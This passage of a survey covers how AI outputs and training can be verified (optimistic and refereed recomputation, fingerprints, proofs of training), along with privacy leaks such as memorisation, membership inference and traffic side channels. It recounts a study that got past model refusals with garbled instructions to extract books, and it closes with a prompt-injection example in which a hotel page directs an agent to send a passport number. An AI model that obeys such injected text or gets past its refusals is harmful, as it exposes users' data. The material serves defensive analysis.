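Suppose the computation has a billion steps, and both sides agree on the contents of the computer's memory at the start but not at the end. The checker posts a Merkle root of the memory after 500 million steps. If the provider agrees with it, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise they look in the first. Each round halves the range, so after 30 rounds they have found a single step where they agree on the memory before it but not after it.

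The contract can recompute that step without the whole memory. opML divides a 4-gigabyte memory into 32-byte pieces and arranges them in a Merkle tree with 27 levels. The parties supply only the pieces that the step uses, with the hashes that link them to the agreed root.

Large models don't fit into 4 gigabytes, and the simulated processor that the contract supports is slow. Conway and colleagues therefore narrow the dispute in two stages. The parties first use their normal hardware to find the disputed operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication. They then run only that operation on the simulated processor.

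An honest provider does far less extra work than if it made a zero-knowledge proof of every answer. The drawback is the challenge period, which Virani (2026), in *AZR*, gives as seven days on Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum. A chatbot user can read the answer immediately while the provider waits a week for its money. But if someone makes an irreversible payment because of a false answer, a successful challenge days later comes too late.

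Refereed recomputation detects errors by comparing providers' results, so it doesn't depend on a volunteer noticing them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee asks both for hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs and finds the first operation where the hashes differ. The referee can be the client's own computer.

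If the providers describe different operations, the referee checks the model's specification. If they claim different inputs, a Merkle proof or the output of an earlier operation shows which is right. The referee recomputes the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same false result, no dispute begins and the client accepts it. The method at least doubles the computing, since two or more providers each do the whole job.

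Neither method keeps the prompt private from the people who check the answer. They can't rerun the model without it.

### Allowing for differences between GPUs

This kind of dispute relies on two honest computers producing identical results. Rounding often makes GPU results differ, so an honest provider could lose its deposit. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

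One remedy is to make the results identical. opML uses whole-number arithmetic and software that rounds the same way on every machine. RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, performs additions in a fixed order. It added 98% overhead to running an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an A100 GPU, so two providers would together do about four times the work of one ordinary run.

That overhead is still small compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. But RepOps was limited to 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, while commercial services usually use numbers with fewer bits and split large models across several GPUs.

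Yao and colleagues accept small differences instead. They measured how much the result of each operation varies across four types of GPU and set a permitted margin from those measurements. The parties narrow a dispute to one operation, as before. A mathematical limit on rounding errors may settle the dispute. If it doesn't, a committee votes on whether the result falls within the permitted margin.

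This added only 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-weight model. In attack tests, no deliberate changes got past the measured margins, but up to 2.4% succeeded when the mathematical limit was the only check. However, the committee needs an honest majority, which is a stronger requirement than one honest checker.

Other methods check for a substituted model without a formal dispute. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer, which rounding affects least, and compresses them to 258 bytes. A checker then runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint.

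The comparison counts how many of the 128 numbers differ in exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The threshold of 38 separated the two groups completely.

But a provider could send the customer text written by a cheap model, run the advertised model over that text once and submit genuine fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

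Token-DiFR, one of the two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The software that serves a model can add random noise to the scores of the possible next tokens and pick the one with the highest total. If the provider and the checker generate the noise from the same seed (starting number), they should pick the same token, except when the top totals are so close that rounding differences change which is highest.

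In tests, over 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below the checker's own choice. A gap of 0.001 could easily be rounding, but many gaps of 2 would suggest a different model. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished an honest model from one compressed to 4-bit weights. It was less reliable at detecting a slight increase in randomness on one model when the honest runs came from two kinds of GPU.

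Customers of services that run openly available models can already use this method. They need a trusted copy of the model and a GPU to run it on, but no blockchain. If they set the randomness to zero, they don't need the provider's seed either.

### Making cheating unprofitable

If a check is reliable, a provider doesn't have to face one for every answer. Let *p* be the probability that someone audits an answer, *g* the extra profit from a cheat that nobody catches, and *S* the loss from one that somebody does, both compared with honest work. On average, cheating loses money when

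*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose a cheaper model saves the provider $0.002 per answer and auditors check 1% of answers. To make the substitution unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed 0.99 × $0.002 ÷ 0.01, which is about $0.20. If auditors check only 0.1%, it must exceed about $2. Conway and colleagues reach an equivalent condition by treating the provider and the checker as players in a game.

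The penalty can be small because the provider gains so little from each cheat. If a false answer let the provider take $50,000 from a customer's trading agent, a 1% audit rate would require a penalty of almost $5 million. Checking every such answer before anyone acts on it would be more sensible. Virani proposes choosing between trusted hardware, optimistic verification and zero-knowledge proofs for each request, according to the money at stake, the risk of attack and the sensitivity of the data. This approach seems reasonable, although several of the supporting measurements are projections.

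A deposit also has to cover everything the provider can gain before it pays the first penalty. In a seven-day challenge period, a busy provider might cheat on a million answers and save $2,000. At a 1% audit rate, somebody would almost certainly catch it, but losing a single $0.20 deposit would not deter it, so the deposit would have to be at least about $2,000.

It is harder to make sure that anyone does the auditing, a problem called the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a check costs $0.001 and catching a cheat earns $0.20. Checking pays only if more than one answer in 200 is false. If providers cheat less often than that, checkers who care only about money will stop, and cheating becomes profitable again.

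Conway and colleagues suggest surprise tests for the checkers. The provider posts a hash of its answer combined with its address. Each checker then works out the answer and hashes it together with the checker's own address. If that hash falls below a set threshold, the checker must respond or pay a fine. A checker who hasn't worked out the answer can't tell whether to respond.

In their example, a check costs $0.001 and a checker has to respond to one answer in a thousand, so a fine just above $1 makes checking worthwhile. They estimate that the tests would add $0.002 to each request, twice the assumed cost of running the model. Checkers would also have to work out every answer, which would eliminate the saving from auditing only 1%.

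Deterrence therefore depends on several assumptions:

- At least one checker is honest and stays online during the challenge period.
- That checker has the model, the prompt and suitable hardware.
- The provider can't predict which answers someone will audit.
- The check rarely misses a cheat or accuses an honest provider.
- The provider can't withdraw its deposit before paying the penalty.

The public cannot run checks that require a copy of the model on most commercial chatbots, because their developers keep the weights secret. A developer could give one trusted auditor access, but customers would then depend on that auditor, and a blockchain would add little.

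The honesty assumption is easier to satisfy when the checkers are independent. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time. This figure assumes independence, and the chance falls to 50% if one company controls all ten.

### Evidence from live networks

In practice, a few participants can hold most of the influence. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency for running AI models and scoring the results. It was the largest decentralised AI project by market value in 2025, at about $2.1 billion. It consists of subnets, separate markets for services such as translation or data storage. Miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the amount of currency deposited with it.

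*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

Rewards followed stake more closely than performance. For miners, reward had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. Even the performance figures are weak evidence of quality, because they come from validators' scores, and validators earn more when they agree with the stake-weighted majority. A high score means that influential validators approved of the work, which doesn't establish that the answer was right or that a particular model produced it.

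Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the network may have become less concentrated since. Wallets are also an imperfect guide to ownership, because one person can have several and a validator's stake can come from many people, though the validator still decides the scores. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which suggests that concentration may ease somewhat as a subnet grows.

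There is less evidence on Gensyn, the decentralised computing company where most of the researchers behind Verde work. Arun and colleagues tested their software on four Nvidia GPUs rather than on a network of strangers competing for money. They left payments to providers and a smart-contract version of the referee for later work. Their benchmarks support the claim that computing can be made reproducible without too much overhead, but they can't show whether enough independent providers would take part.

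Allen and colleagues report that decentralised infrastructure has yet to gain real adoption in mainstream AI, and that its supporters still need to compare its costs rigorously with those of centralised services. A customer who only wants to check that a provider is running the open model it advertises can probably do so more cheaply with a few test prompts and a rented GPU.

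## Can anyone prove how a model was trained, and on what data?

A customer can confirm which model answered without learning how it was trained. A proof of training, as Peng and colleagues define it, certifies that a model's weights came from running a declared training procedure on committed data. The developer also has to commit to the starting weights, because different starting weights usually produce a different model, even with the same data and procedure.

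Training changes the weights in small steps. For example, a model with a single weight, *w*, predicts *y* = *wx*. It starts at *w* = 2, and the first training example has *x* = 3 and *y* = 9. The model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the weight by a small factor (0.1 here) times the error times the input, so *w* rises by 0.1 × 3 × 3, to 2.9. A second example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, raises it to 2.91.

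The proof has to show that 2.91 follows from the committed 2, the two committed examples and the rule. If the developer had secretly changed the 9 to a 6, the final weight would have been 2.1, and no valid proof would connect it to the committed data.

### Keeping the proof of a long run short

To prove an answer, a provider only has to prove that it ran one text through the model, which is called a forward pass. To prove training, a developer has to cover every training step, and each step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an update to the weights. A large run can have millions of steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so if a single step were left unproved, the developer could substitute any weights at that point.

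If the developer proved each training step separately, the verifier would have a huge number of proofs to check. Recursive proofs avoid this. At step 2, the developer proves both that it calculated the step correctly and that the checking program accepts its proof of step 1. At step 3, it does the same with the proof of step 2, and so on. Checking the last proof therefore checks the whole run, and that proof is no larger than the earlier ones. The developer's total work still grows with each step.

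Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used recursion in a system called Kaizen, which they tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.36 megabytes regardless of the run's length, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. But each training step took 22 minutes to prove, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about five months. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, reduced proving time to 70 seconds per step for a network of similar size that predicts text one character at a time.

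### Proofs for language models

Proofs of training for language models have mostly covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A popular method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced proofs for LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step with a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU.

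Liao and colleagues describe proving a training step with VeriLoRA as about a thousand times slower than running it. In their figures for the smallest model, a step takes 0.89 seconds to run and 122 seconds to prove, which is about 137 times as long, or about 310 times if the 156 seconds spent on commitments are included. A thousand such steps would take 15 minutes to run and 34 hours to prove, not counting commitments. VeriLoRA produces separate proofs for every step, so checking them all would take another half an hour, longer than the training itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proving for LoRA, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, with a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes.

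zkLLMPoT is easy to misread, because its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training but it doesn't prove that any training took place. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the developer commit to the finished weights first. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer can't tune the model to the test, because it sees the texts only after committing. The cost doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof ignores the run altogether.

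A buyer may want to know how well a model predicts a particular kind of text. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical text cut a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. Their method could easily detect a difference of that size. But a developer that reached 0.99 by training on stolen medical records would also pass, because the test doesn't check where the training data came from.

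| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image network, 10 million weights | All steps so far | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s | Abbaszadeh and colleagues |
| SUMMER, 2025 | Character-level text network, 12 million weights | All steps so far | 70 s per step | 165 kB | 0.02 s | Li and Fan |
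| VeriLoRA, 2026 | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on one example | 122 to 249 s | – (commitments of 136 to 233 MB) | 1.9 to 3.7 s | Liao and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 s | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Liang and colleagues |

The Kaizen figures come from a preprint. Liang and colleagues quote later figures of 882 seconds per step for proving and 218 for commitments, with a proof size of 1.63 megabytes. Their own times are less reliable than the others because they timed the main operations separately on made-up inputs and added up the results.

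Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, rather than proving each training step. This suits simple statistical models, but it is hard to see how it could work for a large language model, because nobody knows the best possible weights for one.

### Recording the run and rechecking a sample

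Existing methods are far from practical for proving how a frontier model was trained. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that these methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

It is much cheaper to record the run and recheck parts of it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see:

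1. The customer hashes the training data, and the provider publishes a hash of the starting model.
2. The provider trains on its usual hardware. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and sends the customer hashes of the values that pass between blocks.
3. When the run is over, the customer picks some blocks at random.
4. A TEE on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the recorded values, allowing for small rounding differences.

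On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, recording made training take 11% to 36% longer and used 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Rechecking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

A customer's chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how much of the training run the provider tampers with. If the provider skips half of the training steps, a customer who rechecks 5% of the blocks will catch it 99.3% of the time. If the provider replaces 10% of the training examples, rechecking 20% of all blocks catches it only 36% of the time, while rechecking 10% of the blocks that read in the data catches it 98% of the time. Tampering with a single block at one step is the hardest to find, and a customer who rechecks half of the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

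A sound proof of training would rule out all of these cheats, except with negligible probability, and anyone could check it. AFTUNE gives one customer a good chance of noticing a cheat, as long as the TEE works. But the suspect is the cloud provider, which has the physical access needed for attacks such as TEE.fail, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE out of their analysis. The training also runs on ordinary hardware, so the provider can read the customer's data.

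Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a version for frontier models in June 2026. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and architecture in advance, then publish hashes of intermediate values throughout the run. An auditor would later pick some steps, and the developer would prove those in zero knowledge, using the GPUs' rounding rules instead of a whole-number approximation. Because a developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened, an auditor's device would also record the traffic between the machines.

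They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built the whole system, and they list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. Many leading models rely on both.

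### Showing that a record was or was not in the data

A developer that has committed to a dataset can answer questions about single records. Suppose the dataset holds four patient records whose hashes are 12, 27, 58 and 91 (real hashes are far longer). The developer sorts the hashes, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root.

Alice's record has the hash 27. To show that the record was in the dataset, the developer gives her the few neighbouring hashes that connect 27 to the root.

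Bob's record has the hash 40. To show that it was not in the list, the developer opens 27 and 58 and proves that they are in positions 2 and 3. Because the list is sorted, 40 would have to come between them, and there is no position between 2 and 3.

This works only if the list is sorted. If the order were 12, 27, 58, 40, the developer could show Bob the same two neighbours and hide his record in position 4. The developer therefore has to prove once that the whole list is sorted. The root must also be the one used in the proof of training. Otherwise, the developer could answer Bob from a dataset it never trained on.

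*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies a related method to a dispute between a bank and a financial technology company. The bank suspects that the company trained a credit model on the bank's customer records, but showing those records to an auditor could break data protection law. The method requires the bank to publish a commitment to its records before the company trains the model. The company later proves whether each record it trained on belongs to the bank's set, without showing the auditor any of the data.

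Each answer is 20 kilobytes and takes 4.5 milliseconds. A million records would require 20 gigabytes and 75 minutes, which seems practical for a lawsuit. The accompanying proof of training works only for linear and logistic regression, which are among the simplest statistical models.

The company makes one commitment to its data for the training proof and another for the record check, and Sharma acknowledges that nothing yet proves that both commitments are to the same data. A dishonest company might be able to train on the bank's records and run the check on other records.

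Even without that gap, the proof would not detect a near-copy. If the company changes a customer's income from 41,200 to 41,201, the record's hash changes completely, and the company can truthfully prove that the original was not in its dataset. The model learns practically the same thing from both. With text, a paraphrase or an extra comma would be enough. An auditor could ask for a proof that no training record closely resembles the disputed one, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as close, and the company would have to compare the disputed record with the whole dataset instead of with two neighbours.

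### Training outside the proved run

A proof of training covers only the steps between two sets of weights. If the starting weights came from a model already trained on Bob's record, his data may still influence the result even though the proof is valid. For a model trained from scratch, the developer can rule this out by generating the starting weights from a public random number. A fine-tuned model also needs a proof for its base model, and no such proof exists for the large models that most companies start from.

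Developers can also keep training after the proved run ends. A user can detect this by checking whether the commitment in the training proof matches the one in the proof of each answer, or the hash that a TEE checks when it loads the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes certifying that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only within set limits. This would expose someone who rewrote large parts of a model while claiming a small update. Whether it stops a small but harmful change depends on how tight the limits are.

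A third workaround is probably the hardest to prevent. A developer could train a separate model on the disputed records, use it to generate new text, and put that text in the committed dataset. The dataset would contain none of the disputed records, and the proof would contain no trace of the other model.

### Correct procedure, lawful data and clean data

People who ask for proof of how a model was trained often want to know whether the developer followed its declared procedure, whether it obtained the data lawfully, and whether anyone planted errors in the data. A proof of training can settle only the first question.

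Suppose a developer buys 50,000 scans from a broker who copied them from a hospital without permission. The developer commits to the scans and trains as declared, so its proof is valid. Trying to prove as well that every scan carries the hospital's digital signature would probably expose this broker. But a signature doesn't prove that the hospital had the right to share the scans. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has to use personal data for the purpose it was collected for, and a court or regulator has to judge whether that purpose includes training a model.

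Rules are easier to enforce when a program can check them by counting. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* enforces quotas on the training data, which could, for example, limit how many examples come from one source. But someone still has to label each example with its true source.

A proof of training also doesn't reveal errors planted in the data before the developer commits to it. If someone relabels 200 tumour scans as healthy before that point, the model learns from the false labels and the proof is still valid. AFTUNE detects changes to the data only if they happen after the customer has hashed it. If investigators later find the 200 scans, the developer can use the commitment to show which of its models were trained on them and need retraining.

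### Joint training by hospitals or banks

Hospitals that each have a few cases of a rare disease could train a better model together, but often can't share patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a coordinator, who combines them. Peng and colleagues note that the hospitals have to trust each other and the coordinator, because federated learning by itself offers no way to verify anyone's work.

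A TEE can take over the coordinator's job, so the coordinator's staff never see the hospitals' changes. The hospitals could also send encrypted records and release the keys only to a training program they have all approved, much as developers can with model weights. Either way, the hospitals still depend on the chip and its physical security.

Proofs deal with a different risk, that of a member cheating. A hospital could send invented changes to save effort or to sabotage the model. With a proof of training, it has to show that it computed its changes from its committed records using the agreed procedure, but the proof can't detect whether the records themselves were invented.

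Sharma's experiment simulated an audit of one company, using a public dataset of credit-card customers and mixing the bank's records with others in various proportions. The check identified every record that came from the bank and flagged no others. Each training step took up to about 3 seconds to prove, and the auditor needed half a second to check the resulting proof of about 80 kilobytes. The results suggest that banks jointly training a simple credit model could use the same kind of check today to see whether a partner had trained on records outside the agreement, although the experiment didn't test a joint project.

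These results come from exact copies and a very simple model. For hospitals that want to train a large image or language model together, a TEE is the more realistic choice for now, because generating a zero-knowledge proof of each step would take far longer than the training itself. Neither tool stops the finished model from leaking information about the patients in its training data.

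## Which risks to data and to AI systems do the tools leave in place?

A TEE does not stop a model from revealing its training data in its answers. Suppose several hospitals train a model inside a TEE that works perfectly, so nobody outside sees a patient's record. They then let other doctors query the model. If it answers with a sentence from a patient's notes, the TEE encrypts the answer on its way to the doctor who asked, but that doctor can still read the sentence.

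A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, because it can hide the weights but not what the answer reveals.

### Text that a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold enough of the passage to reproduce it. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a novel, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers had tried 258 garbled versions of the instruction, then produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 versions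 and stopped after the first chapter.

A very famous novel is an extreme case. The researchers also tried eleven books still in copyright, and in most tests they recovered 10% or less of the text.

A model can also reproduce training text by predicting it correctly, without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of similar passages outside its training data. Roughly 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

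Language models reproduce less of their training data when users aren't trying to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three open models. The longest stretch that a reply shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompts were natural sentences, and 25 to 32 when they were the openings of training documents. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much as they did under attack, but this was mostly software licences, code and templates.

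A model that repeats private records is more worrying than one that repeats novels. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on patient notes that repeated dates, places and other identifying details. The researchers confirmed these against the original notes. But *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that studies of clinical models mostly assume the attacker already has part of the patient's note. An attacker without it would probably learn less.

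A filter that blocks exact copies of training data protects it only partially, because a paraphrase can reveal the same facts. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training information can still be recovered after exact reproduction is blocked.

Prompts can also leak through answers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers put a secret word in the prompt, asked models to write stories, and had other models guess the word. The guessers could detect it from the stories. Telling the writers to hide the word didn't help. For six of the seven models, the guessers then did worse than chance, which means the writer was avoiding the word in a recognisable way.

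*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a monitor inside the TEE. If the monitor finds a leak, another model rewrites the answer to remove the protected item and any indirect descriptions of it. This approach seems sensible for names and diagnoses, but a monitor could easily miss something as subtle as the theme of a story.

### Guessing who was in the training data

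Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, anyone who learns that Alice's record was included also learns that she has HIV, even if the model never outputs any of her record.

Models tend to predict text slightly better if they trained on it. An attacker can therefore score a text by how well the model predicts it, adjusting for how predictable the text is in general. One way to estimate that is to measure how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Researchers usually report an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text the model didn't train on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

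*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of four sizes. The best reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the simple compression method did as well as any other. On text from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, that method reached only 0.59. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect.

Higher figures may be misleading, because many earlier tests compared old web pages from a model's training data with newer pages it had not trained on. An attack could therefore succeed just by telling old pages from new ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a classifier that did well on such tests without using the model. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups by date, quality and vocabulary wherever they could. When they deliberately let the groups differ, an attack's AUC changed by as much as 0.42.

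*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned records into multiple-choice questions and reached an average AUC of 0.873 on six older models. Fine-tuned models also seem more exposed. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack reached 0.90 and 0.94 on two such models when it could compare each one with its version before fine-tuning, but only 0.61 and 0.64 without that comparison. If a hospital fine-tunes a freely available model, attackers can make this comparison because anyone can download the original.

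Weak signals also add up across many records. Suppose a test flags 55% of training records and 50% of other records, which is nearly useless for Alice. It would flag about 550 of 1,000 independent records if the developer had trained on them and about 500 if not, with a typical random variation of only 16. This could help a bank that suspects a company of training on its customer files.

### Differential privacy

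Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what comes out of a computation. Let *M* be a training procedure that uses some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains Alice's record and the other doesn't. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

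Let *S* be all the models that would lead an insurer to refuse Alice cover, and suppose the chance of getting one of them without her record is 2%. If ε is 0.1, adding her record can raise this chance to at most 2.2%. If ε is 1, the limit is 5.4%. If ε is 5, the formula gives almost 300%, which doesn't limit the chance at all because no probability can exceed 100%.

The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be in or out of the dataset can become at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε is 1. These limits hold however clever the attacker is and whatever they know about the other records.

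To achieve this, developers usually cap each record's effect on a training step and then add random noise. In the earlier example of a one-weight model, the first record moved the weight by 0.9. A private version might cap each record's effect at 0.2 and add enough noise to hide a change of that size. Developers mostly use a slightly looser definition, which lets the limit fail with a tiny probability.

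The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, so developers are tempted to choose a large ε. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If Alice's phone number appears in ten records, the limit for all ten is e^(10ε). Nor does the guarantee protect her from general findings. If the data link smoking to lung cancer, an insurer can apply this to Alice, who smokes, whether or not she took part. Chen and colleagues found that defences based on differential privacy weakened their attack but didn't stop it, which is consistent with a definition that only limits an attacker's advantage.

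Differential privacy complements the three tools because it controls a different leak. The hospitals need a TEE to hide the records during training, and differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals about any one record. People who receive the model can't tell from it whether the developer added the noise. A proof of training or an attestation could show that the developer did, if it also covers how the random numbers were chosen. A public log could record each use of the same data, which matters because the values of ε add up across uses.

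### What encrypted replies reveal to an eavesdropper

Chatbots usually send their replies one or a few tokens at a time, so that users can start reading right away. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a constant. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see the size of each piece and the delays between them.

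*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that this series of sizes and delays can reveal the subject of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and delays alone. For 17 of 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

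McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. The experiment is too small to support this firmly, because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, the classifier would raise five false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or recommend interpreting the result cautiously.

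They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

- Adding text of random length to each piece lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%.
- Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections before the study came out, while some other companies declined or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, says that random padding on its Azure service reduced the danger to a level that the company no longer considers a practical risk. That claim is plausible for the attack Microsoft tested, but *NetEcho* (2025) reported that existing defences failed against a stronger attack in seven common settings.

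Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found that hiding one feature of the traffic, such as packet size, leaves others that reveal much the same information. Their classifiers used only the reply traffic to identify which of six kinds of task a user had set, and were right 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten jobs a team of AI agents was doing from one agent's traffic, with 66.5% or 78% accuracy depending on how the team was organised. The tests used small models on the researchers' own server, and the attacker knew all the possible tasks and jobs in advance, so real conversations would probably be harder to classify.

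A TEE doesn't hide traffic patterns, because the packets still have to cross the network. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proves that an attested gateway keeps messages confidential, but the theorem explicitly includes the length, direction and timing of traffic in what leaks. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* pads every answer to the same number of tokens, so response time no longer depends on the answer, but a one-word reply takes as long as the longest one.

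Other customers of the same service can sometimes measure delays as well. Servers save work by storing intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. An attacker can send guesses at another customer's prompt and see which one gets a faster reply. One proposed defence adds random delays, but *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that attackers can average out the noise over repeated requests. In *Mirage* (2026), the server delays only requests that look like part of an attack, and makes a stored prompt appear as slow as a new one. Giving each customer a separate store would be simpler, but the provider would lose the savings from sharing.

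### Poisoned models, hidden instructions and wrong answers

The tools do catch some ways of making an AI system misbehave. The table separates these from similar failures that would pass every check.

| Failure | What the tools can catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Someone edits the weights after the developer has committed to them | Someone plants the behaviour before the commitment |
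| Hidden instructions | The host or a reseller adds text to the customer's prompt on the way | The instructions are in a web page that the agent was supposed to read |
| Wrong answer | A cheaper model produced the answer, or the host altered it | The approved model produced the answer |

The middle column is valuable if the service makes the necessary checks, such as comparing the hash of the weights. Without the tools, a customer is unlikely to notice a silent change of model or an administrator tampering with the server.

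If a file was poisoned before it was hashed, the proofs and attestations are still valid, and a blockchain preserves the hash of the poisoned file. These records help only afterwards, when investigators want to identify every answer that came from that file.

Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, mainly threaten agents. Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains invisible instructions for AI systems to send the customer's passport number to a certain address. The model receives the request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow either. If it sends the number, a proof would show that the model computed its output correctly from that sequence, and an attestation would show that the approved software was running. An oracle could confirm that the text came from the hotel's website, and a log could help investigators find the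 page later.

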